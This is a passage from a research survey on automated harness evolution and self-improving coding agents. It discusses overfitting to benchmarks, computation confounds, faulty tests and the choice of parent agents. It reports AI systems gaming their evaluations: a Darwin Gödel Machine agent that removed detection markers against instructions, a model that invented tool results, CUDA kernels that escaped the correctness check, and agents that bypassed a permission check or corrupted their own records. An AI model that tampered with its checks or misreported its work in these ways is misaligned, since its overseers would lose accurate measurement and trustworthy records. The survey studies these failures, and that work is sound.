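The most extreme case was on ALFWorld, where a model with only 0.8 billion parameters solved none of the 50 selection games with its original harness. Meta-Harness, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 as proposer, expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code listed likely places for 47 kinds of object and contained fixed recipes, such as taking anything that needs cooling to the fridge. It scored 100% without ever calling the model. (It also won 93.3% of the held-out games, which follow the same rules.)

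A program that plays ALFWorld almost perfectly at very little cost is a great result for somebody who only wants to win at ALFWorld. But the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model plans and acts, and the program's score no longer depends on the model.

On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 selection questions included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. All three systems found the pattern: Meta-Harness wrote code to pick the option, SkillOpt made it the default in its advice, and AHE added an instruction to the prompt. Using a stronger model does not prevent such overfitting. When Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the tasks and proposed the changes under AHE, its whole gain of 48.6 points was overfitting.

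CREATE rewards large sets of good, varied answers, so more calls to the model help. The harness that Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 calls per question, and giving the original harness the same computation recovered 49% of the gain. For one Qwen model, the original harness beat the evolved one when given the same computation.

The signs of real improvement were much clearer on SWE-bench. The largest gain there was 33.3 points, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 94% of it remained after both corrections. The evolved harness had gained a check for failures in parsing the agent's commands, which is useful for any repair.

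### Why *O* is a lower bound and *G* an upper bound

An analyst can disable only the shortcuts they find and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any others stay in the supposedly clean version, and the gain they produce counts towards *G*. Overfitting is therefore at least *O*, and the improvement that would carry over to other tasks is at most *G*.

In two other SWE-bench results, the harness for Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.3 points (four tasks) and the harness for Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 12.5 points (six tasks). The analysis found no shortcuts or extra computation, so it attributed both gains entirely to *G*. But both harnesses then did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. Some of *G* may also be due to the winner's curse, which the significance test does not correct for.

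The bounds also assume that the audit removes only shortcuts. If it removes useful advice by mistake, *O* comes out too high. Even so, the drop on held-out tasks suggests that the general picture is correct. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the selection gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8.

### Is evolving a harness better than trying again?

Harness-Delta Attribution counts the computation that a finished harness uses, but not what it cost to find. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, include the search in the budget. They gave each of four methods five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1:

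- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but gives each attempt a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution attempts every task once per round and revises one shared harness between rounds. The researchers used AHE for this, without the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

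The original harness had a single tool, for running shell commands. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, each over two runs:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. In repeated sampling, it picked the attempt it judged best out of five. Evolution had no scores, so it used its latest harness, which did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original (68.2).

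With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed, and evolution again came last. The best evolved harness scored 69.7 on a single attempt, against 67.6 for the original. The paper compares this 69.7 with the 82.0 for repeated sampling, which is unfair because the 82.0 allows five attempts. Evolution scored 79.0 when it was also allowed five, so the fair gap is 3.0 points rather than 12.3.

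Evolution could still be worthwhile because a team evolves a harness only once, while repeated sampling takes five attempts on every future task. Even a slightly better harness could therefore save computation in the long run, provided the improvement carried over to new tasks. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more, and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after. With only 34 test tasks, a gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected, but the result gives no reason to expect one. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help either, as the held-out score went from 63.3 to 63.0.

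### Where evolution did better

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a capable model with a shell can already solve most of the tasks it will ever solve. They therefore tried long games, where agents still do badly and get detailed feedback as they play. The agent revised its harness separately for each game, so the results are about adapting to one task rather than finding a reusable design.

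ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that come without instructions, and finishing levels in fewer moves earns a higher score. Letting the agent revise its harness, rather than only refine its play under a fixed one, raised the average score on 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% in both cases. When the agent could revise only its notes, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9, so writing new tools and instructions made a large difference.

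In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misjudged their size. With only notes to revise, it tried combinations for 1,415 moves and finished one of six levels. When it was allowed to write tools, it wrote a short program to read the symbols pixel by pixel, found that matching symbols could be rotated or reflected, and finished all six levels in 256 moves.

Both methods had the same budget of moves on ARC-AGI-3 (2,000 per game), but not the same budget of tokens. Thinking and running tools didn't count as moves, and the agents ran their own tools 132 to 197 times per game on average. Some of the 80% gain may therefore come from extra computation. The comparison on five games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long-running tasks, was stricter because both methods had 12 hours, including the time spent revising the harness. Revising it raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7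 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, about 11% on average. It led to a higher score in seven of the ten comparisons.

There is also evidence for harnesses that teams can reuse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 SWE-bench tasks and tested it on the other 450. Their system, HarnessCompass, bans any change that names a particular task, test or piece of the software under repair. Each change has to be a general rule with a condition that the agent can check on a task it has never seen. The system also asks the agent what got in its way, and it develops tools and written guidance separately before merging them. The table adds these parts one at a time:

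| Harness | 50 selection tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, ban only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Ban, feedback and separate development | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE and the ban-only version score equally well on the selection tasks, but AHE keeps only about a third of its gain on unseen tasks. Adding the agent's feedback improved the selection score but made the harness worse on unseen tasks, which is overfitting. The full system gained 8.8 points on unseen tasks, and its harness also raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model it was not evolved for, from 70.2% to 73.6% on those tasks.

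A gain of 8.8 points on 450 tasks is too large to attribute to luck. But the original harness had only a shell tool, so some of the gain may come from adding features that any well-developed harness already has. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning to isolate the effect of the harness, and they ran no compute-matched baseline. It is therefore unclear how much the original harness would have gained from a few extra attempts or more reasoning.

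### Cost, reliability and transfer

If gains came mainly from extra computation, evolved harnesses should cost much more to run. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the running costs of 16 evolved agents, all based on GPT-5.4. They used four evolution methods, two starting harnesses and two benchmarks (banking customer service and Terminal-Bench 2). They ran every agent eight times on every task.

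The average success rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases, by at most 6.6 points. Eight of those 11 agents cost more per attempt than the original, but only by 1% to 26%, far less than the cost of making five attempts instead of one. The other three cost less. On Terminal-Bench, for example, AHE raised the success rate of a simple harness called MiniSWE from 65.9% to 70.2% and lowered the cost of an attempt from $0.77 to $0.64. An agent that costs more per attempt can also cost less overall. On the banking tasks, another AHE agent solved 56.7% of tasks at least once in four attempts, while the original solved 54.6% in eight attempts and cost more in total.

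The search cost between $723 and $2,373 per agent. The cheaper Terminal-Bench agent cost $853 to evolve and saves about 13 cents per attempt, so on running costs alone it would pay for itself after roughly 6,300 attempts.

The gains do not seem to come from generic advice alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues added generic advice to the original harnesses, such as to check tools and verify results, and success rates stayed about the same or fell. They also tested 16 specific changes from the evolved agents one at a time, and 15 did better than the generic advice.

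Ten of the 16 agents improved on tasks the search had not used. AHE gained about 8 points on the 20 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks with MiniSWE and about 3 with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. These gains conflict with the flat result in *Rethinking*. The newer study ran 20 rounds of evolution, compared with 5 in *Rethinking*, which may explain the difference, but both test sets are small.

The gains were less dependable on other benchmarks. The banking agents were tested on a different set of customer-service tasks, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software projects. The average success rate improved in only 7 of the 16 cases.

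An evolved agent can also lose tasks that the original could solve. All 16 agents solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight runs, and failed in all eight runs on some that the original had solved. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, work out what this means for an agent that is already good. If the original solves a share *p* of tasks, and the new harness rescues a share *r* of the failures but breaks a share *q* of the successes, the net gain is

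(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*

The original agent solved 73.2% of DeepSWE tasks, nearly three times as many as it failed. Failing 10% of the tasks it had solved would therefore cancel out the gain from solving 27% of the tasks it had failed.

Xia and colleagues evolved harnesses on one set of software tasks and then tested them on a separate set, DeepSWE. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for evolution but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, where it turned 12.7% of all attempts from failure to success and 16.8% from success to failure. Their own method, TransHarness, gives advice only in situations that resemble an earlier failure. It turned about as many failures into successes (13.0% of attempts) but fewer successes into failures (9.7%), for a net gain of 3.2 points. The plausible range for that gain is from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8. Some of these changes in outcome must also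 be due to luck.

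## When does selection keep designs that tamper with the measurement?

An overfitted harness gets its score by completing the selection tasks, whereas tampering makes the results themselves misleading. A selection loop keeps a tampered design if the tampering does not lower the score and nobody checks anything else. One of the clearest cases comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the archive-based system in which a coding agent rewrites itself.

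### A perfect score for DGM

DGM's agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in long conversations sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, it reported that six tests had run and passed when it had run none. The invented result stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later took it as evidence that its code worked, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped develop the system.

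The researchers ran a separate search to see whether DGM could stop agents from inventing tool results. They scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. To detect this, the harness added special markers to its record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call without making one.

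On each task, an agent could get up to one point for a log with no sign of invented tool use. It could get a second point only then, for using tools every time it called the model. This presumably stops an agent from scoring well by never using tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

In 150 iterations, the best honest agent scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting any tool result from the text if no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original. The second change replaced the markers with a different record format, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. The check could then no longer detect the problem, which was still there.

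The edit looks like ordinary tidying, and a comment in the new code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers. The code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. The researchers caught the change because DGM stores every agent's ancestry and edits, so they could look up what had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect. A rise of only a few points would have given the researchers less reason to look.

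Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that such gaming happened more often when the functions were visible, but give no counts. Hiding the functions did not prevent the gaming, because the agents could still see the markers in their own code.

### Selection was finding faults long before language models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which also describes the somersaulting creatures, includes several cases in which random changes and selection were enough to defeat an evaluator.

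GenProg repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the variants that do best on a set of tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One variant had deleted the files, and the scoring script gave full marks when they were missing, so its competitors got perfect scores too, even though their code was still broken. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list. That program passed a weak test without changing the measurement, whereas deleting the files corrupted the measurement for every candidate, which is a good reason to give each one its own copy of the test environment.

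Evaluators can also fail at extreme values. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. The solutions applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they met them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed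 them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking the copying rate along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The collection contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, so it illustrates the variety of faults that selection can find but can't be used to estimate how often selection finds them.

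### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI had a more embarrassing case in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels for graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels up to 381 times as fast as the standard version, but the median speedup across 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

Sakana AI already knew that its system could cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier run of the standard version. Outside analysts then failed to confirm the published speedups. Sakana AI admitted that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correctness. The company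 apologised and made the evaluation more robust. A kernel that doesn't have to be correct can be extremely fast, so a search for speed will favour kernels that escape the check.

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, some of which had produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A single fake speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5 to the average of 200 tasks. Leaving out the flawed tasks also removed any honest gains on them. The drop to 1.49 is not a direct correction of the February claims, because those covered a different set of tasks.

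Other studies have measured how often gaming occurs on kernel tasks. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 14.5% of the kernels that agents submitted. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* let agents improve their code against public tests and then scored it on hidden ones. The public score rose but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count every kind of gaming, so overfitting and luck must account for some of them. Gaming does not always increase with more steps. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate fell from 55% to 32% along one selected lineage.

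### When the design can't edit the evaluator

Putting the evaluator out of a design's reach is an obvious precaution, but it does not always prevent gaming. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, cannot modify the function that scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports using it on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited loopholes in the set-up. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can only check a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them can pass.

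*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for AlphaEvolve and a study in which 11 mathematicians used it to run more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Early work with in-house specialists had already shown that scores could rise without the programs getting better. The interface therefore lets users test the evaluator before starting an expensive search, and a separate AI agent looks for known ways to game the evaluator. Even so, the mathematicians had to keep revising their problem statements and scoring functions as they saw what the search produced.

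Benchmarks for agents can have serious faults too. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that University of California researchers built an agent to exploit how eight benchmarks run and score tasks. It scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agents and the evaluation.

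The models at the top of those leaderboards did not necessarily cheat, but a selection loop using such a benchmark could reach the maximum score with a useless design, and a loop that tries hundreds of variants has hundreds of chances to find one. The risk is probably higher if the proposer can see how the scoring works. Buntz notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found gaming in up to 100% of attempts on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. That agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw when they left DGM's check visible.

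### An audit of real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in the published records of several of the searches described earlier. They classify each case in two ways. One is by the job in the loop that the edit corrupts: running a design, scoring its output, choosing which designs to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later iterations. The other is by the obligation that the edit breaks. There are seven obligations, shown here with invented examples from the bug-fixing agent:

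| Obligation | What must hold | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The score supports the conclusion drawn from it | The harness counts a bug as fixed because the agent says so |
| Fidelity | Records match what happened | The agent fixes 27 bugs and the log says 31 |
| Procedure | Each step follows the agreed method | The candidate skips a review that the incumbent had to pass |
| Access | The agent uses only what it is allowed to use | The proposer reads the held-out bugs |
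| Protected files | Files that must not change stay the same | An edit alters one of the tests |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version | An old harness's score appears under a new one's name |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Checks that run out of time vanish from the log |

The last example, the accidental slip in the test-running tool, counts as tampering because the classification does not depend on intent. It also does not depend on whether the edit raised the design's score.

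Real edits lack reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues made a test for auditors. They took recorded changes from DGM, *Hyperagents* and AFlow and had GPT-5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. Both edits in a pair are in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. An auditor therefore can't succeed just by recognising GPT-5.6 Sol's coding style.

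In one task, the auditor had to judge lines that the researchers pointed out. In the other, it had to find the tampering in the whole change. Five of the ten auditors did as follows:

| Auditor | Correct on given lines | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
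| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Gemini missed most of the tampering, while the trained Qwen model flagged nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because it was cheap and fairly accurate. It examined each iteration once. (ADAS is the paper's name for Meta Agent Search. ScientistOne, an automated research system, does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.)

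| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the average number, over several runs, of findings that entered anywhere in the best agent's ancestry and were still present at the end. In DGM and HyperAgents, some dated from the first ten iterations and survived runs of 80 to 100. Several of AFlow's final workflows had none, though its searches lasted at most 20 rounds. The records for ADAS do not show which design descended from which, so nobody can trace its findings this way.

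### How much tampering is there really?

These figures depend on how often Luna's flags are right. If *p* is the share of edits that are tampered, *r* the share of tampered edits that the auditor finds, and *f* the share of benign edits that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The share of Luna's flags that are right depends on how many edits are tampered with, which nobody knows for these runs. If 100 of 1,000 edits were tampered with, Luna would flag about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 57 of the 900 benign ones, so 57% of its flags would be right. That figure would be 84% if 30% of edits were tampered with, and about 20% if 2% were.

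Iterations with many edits are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because Luna's error rate is per edit and the percentages for the five systems are per iteration. If an iteration has ten benign edits and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937^10, or 48%. False alarms alone could therefore produce a high percentage. Luna probably makes fewer of them on real edits, though, because the test deliberately used benign edits that resembled tampering, and most real edits do not.

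Luna also missed a quarter of the planted edits, and it may miss a larger share of real tampering. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, wrote the planted edits, which may make them easier for Luna to detect than tampering that arises by accident. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the percentages still come from a single cheap auditor. A figure such as 63.1% for DGM is best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look.

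Many of the findings are also much less serious than a faked score. Breaches of procedure made up 50% of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS. In AFlow, the most common problem was provenance (48%). In DGM, the largest group was records that did not match what had happened, but these made up only 27% of its findings. This breakdown is rough, because Luna assigned the right obligation to only about 61% of the planted edits it found.

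Some of the flagged code could not have changed the official score. HyperAgents had the largest share of findings in scoring code, 59%, but its programs cannot edit the evaluator that decides their official scores. Those findings probably concern code the programs wrote to judge or track their own work. DGM likewise gets its scores from the benchmark's own tests, so the audit is not evidence that its rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench was fake. The audit does suggest that self-editing agents often damage the records and procedures people would need to check such a result.

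The audit also does not show that selection favours tampering. To show that, Wang and colleagues would have to compare how often flagged and clean changes leave descendants. A harmless edit that Luna flagged by mistake can survive for 80 iterations just as easily as a harmful one. Many flagged edits may have survived because they were part of the same change as useful ones, since a loop keeps or discards each change as a whole. Such edits can survive especially easily in DGM, because it admits almost any agent that can still edit code.

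### Why inheritance makes tampering worse

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, so the workaround isn't passed on. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the workaround too.

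Suppose 2% of the changes that a loop accepts introduce tampering that raises the score. If every agent started afresh with one change, about 2% of the agents would contain tampering. In a lineage with 50 accepted changes, the chance that at least one introduced tampering is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. A loop that accepts only higher scores would then usually reject a correction, as with the slip in the test-running tool, so most lineages of this length could end up with tampering.

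Selection doesn't protect tampering that leaves the score unchanged, so a later rewrite may remove it by chance. But selection doesn't favour removing it either, and its effects can add up. An agent that keeps faulty records passes them to its descendants, which may use them to decide what to change next.

If an archive has complete records, a team that finds the edit responsible can go back to the last agent without it. The team may then have to give up dozens of later improvements, or copy them over one by one and retest them, because their old scores came from an unreliable measurement. Even after that, Gong and colleagues point out, the edit's effects can survive in material derived from the edited agent, such as saved skills or a model trained on its output.

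Descendants that share a fault may have inherited it or acquired it separately. If three versions of the bug-fixing harness all lose the record of checks that timed out, they may have copied the fault from a common ancestor, or the same proposer may have introduced it three times because the scoring script rewards it. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend tracing where each change came from and testing the descendants independently. If the versions inherited the fault, the team can remove it from the ancestor and rebuild, but if it arose three times, the team has to repair the scoring script first, or the loop will soon select the fault again.

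## Can a true score still pick the wrong design?

Suppose the bug-fixing team has repaired its scoring script, run every harness often enough to average out luck, and checked that no harness tampers with its results. The highest-scoring harness can still be the wrong one to keep. It may be a poor starting point for the next version, the tests may reject good repairs, or the harness may have got worse at something the tests don't cover.

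### A good agent can be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the DGM paper's assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak link between the two abilities.

In an invented example, harness A fixes 30 of the 50 bugs and harness B fixes 27. A's tools depend on each other in ways that make any edit risky, while B's code is easy to change. Each has had three children:

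| Harness | Bugs it fixes | Bugs its children fix | Success rate of the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27, 26, 25 | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| B | 27 | 31, 32, 33 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |

B is the better parent because all its children beat A. But in a choice between the two, DGM's formula would pick A 55% of the time, because it uses only an agent's own score and its number of working children. B's children still enter the archive and can become parents themselves, but the formula never counts the poor results of A's children against A.

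The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) does count them. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score, on average, of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. Nobody can know that in advance, so HGM estimates it with the success rate of the whole family so far:

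successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

The search then repeats these steps:

1. Decide whether to create an agent or test an existing one. HGM creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
2. To create an agent, draw a random number for each possible parent from a Beta distribution based on its clade's successes and failures. The highest draw wins. Early in a search, B would beat A about 94% of the time.
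3. To test an agent, make the same kind of draw from each agent's own record and run the winner on one more task.
4. Make the draws less random as the budget runs out.

Step 3 gives more tests to strong agents, so they count for more in their clade's success rate. It also saves money, because an agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops getting more.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a search that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that finding proofs uses no resources. HGM can only estimate clade metaproductivity, and for an agent without children the estimate is the agent's own success rate, which is what DGM uses.

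The researchers measured the mismatch by running each method and correlating its estimate for each parent with the best score among that parent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They left the branch with the best descendant out of HGM's estimates, which would otherwise have included the result they were meant to predict. SICA is another system in which coding agents edit themselves. The weighted figures count estimates more heavily when they are based on more tests.

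| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score is a weak guide to how well its descendants perform. The family's success rate is a better guide in every column, but on SWE-bench its unweighted advantage over SICA is small. The rows also come from separate searches, so they cover different agents.

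HGM's advantage in the final results is less certain. Each method could run up to 800 tests, and all three started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM's best agent reached 56.7% and DGM's 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. SICA's best agent reached 50.0%, but SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5%, DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. HGM also used much less processor time than DGM, 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, but some of that difference comes from running many steps in parallel, not from choosing better parents.

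A longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and the original 34.8%. The leading human-designed agent scored 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine of Iacob and colleagues chooses its parents by the same clade rule.)

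### Do better agents make better edits?

DGM's assumption could still be right if skilled agents improved themselves faster. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tested this on DGM's public logs. In the main SWE-bench run, edits by higher-scoring parents were not more useful. If anything, the gain from an edit shrank as the parent's score rose, though the trend was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. The analysis measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the gain on the other, so that regression to the mean would not create a false trend.

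The edits didn't seem to target particular faults. DGM shows a model one randomly chosen failure and asks for a general improvement. In 12 of 145 modifications, the child agent fixed the failure that had prompted the edit, compared with 16.4 expected if that failure had no special influence. A typical edit in the main run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six.

A search can make progress with edits that make no difference on average, as long as it keeps the good ones. Rong He simulated DGM with edits of this kind that varied as much as the real ones. The best score in a typical simulated run was 51%, and the real DGM reached 50%. For the version without an archive, the simulations reached 24% and the real run reached 23%. DGM's rising score is therefore not evidence that its agents got better at improving themselves, although the simulations don't prove that its edits had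 no average benefit.

Two findings from the logs favour DGM. Children inherited most of their parents' advantage, so breeding from a high scorer gives the next edit a better starting point even if the edit itself is no better. Self-editing also produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. The original agent's success rate on SWE-bench fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, perhaps because the code had become less like its own. An agent may therefore edit its own code well without having better ideas about what to change. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a direct comparison of two improvers in another system, AIDE², was inconclusive.

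### When the tests are wrong

DGM and HGM selected agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of the audit that led to that decision.

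The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required details of the original programmer's solution that a correct repair did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the problem description had not mentioned.
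- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

In one narrow case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair with a different function name fails before the tests start. In one wide case, the original programmer had fixed three separate faults at once. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the fault they were asked to fix and still fail.

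The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have bad tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of those were solvable and all the other problems were fair, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A test that no design can pass is fairly harmless to a selection loop, because it lowers every design's score equally and doesn't change which one wins. Bad tests do damage when some designs pass them and others fail. Narrow tests favour a design that guesses the original programmer's choices, and wide tests favour one that does more than it was asked. These tests matter more as agents improve, because once every design solves the fair problems, their scores differ only on the unfair ones.

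Some models can recall requirements that a problem's description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled it from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original repair or specific details for at least some problems, so the models had probably seen those problems in training. If a loop keeps the model fixed, every harness uses a model with the same training, but the loop could still favour instructions that lead the model to recall the published repair instead of working out its own.

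OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. Some tests were so weak that they passed incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Weak tests are a particular problem for selection because a design that does half the job gets full marks and may be cheaper and faster than one that finishes it.

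### What the score leaves out

Even perfect tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked at whether agents become less safe as they get better at their measured task.

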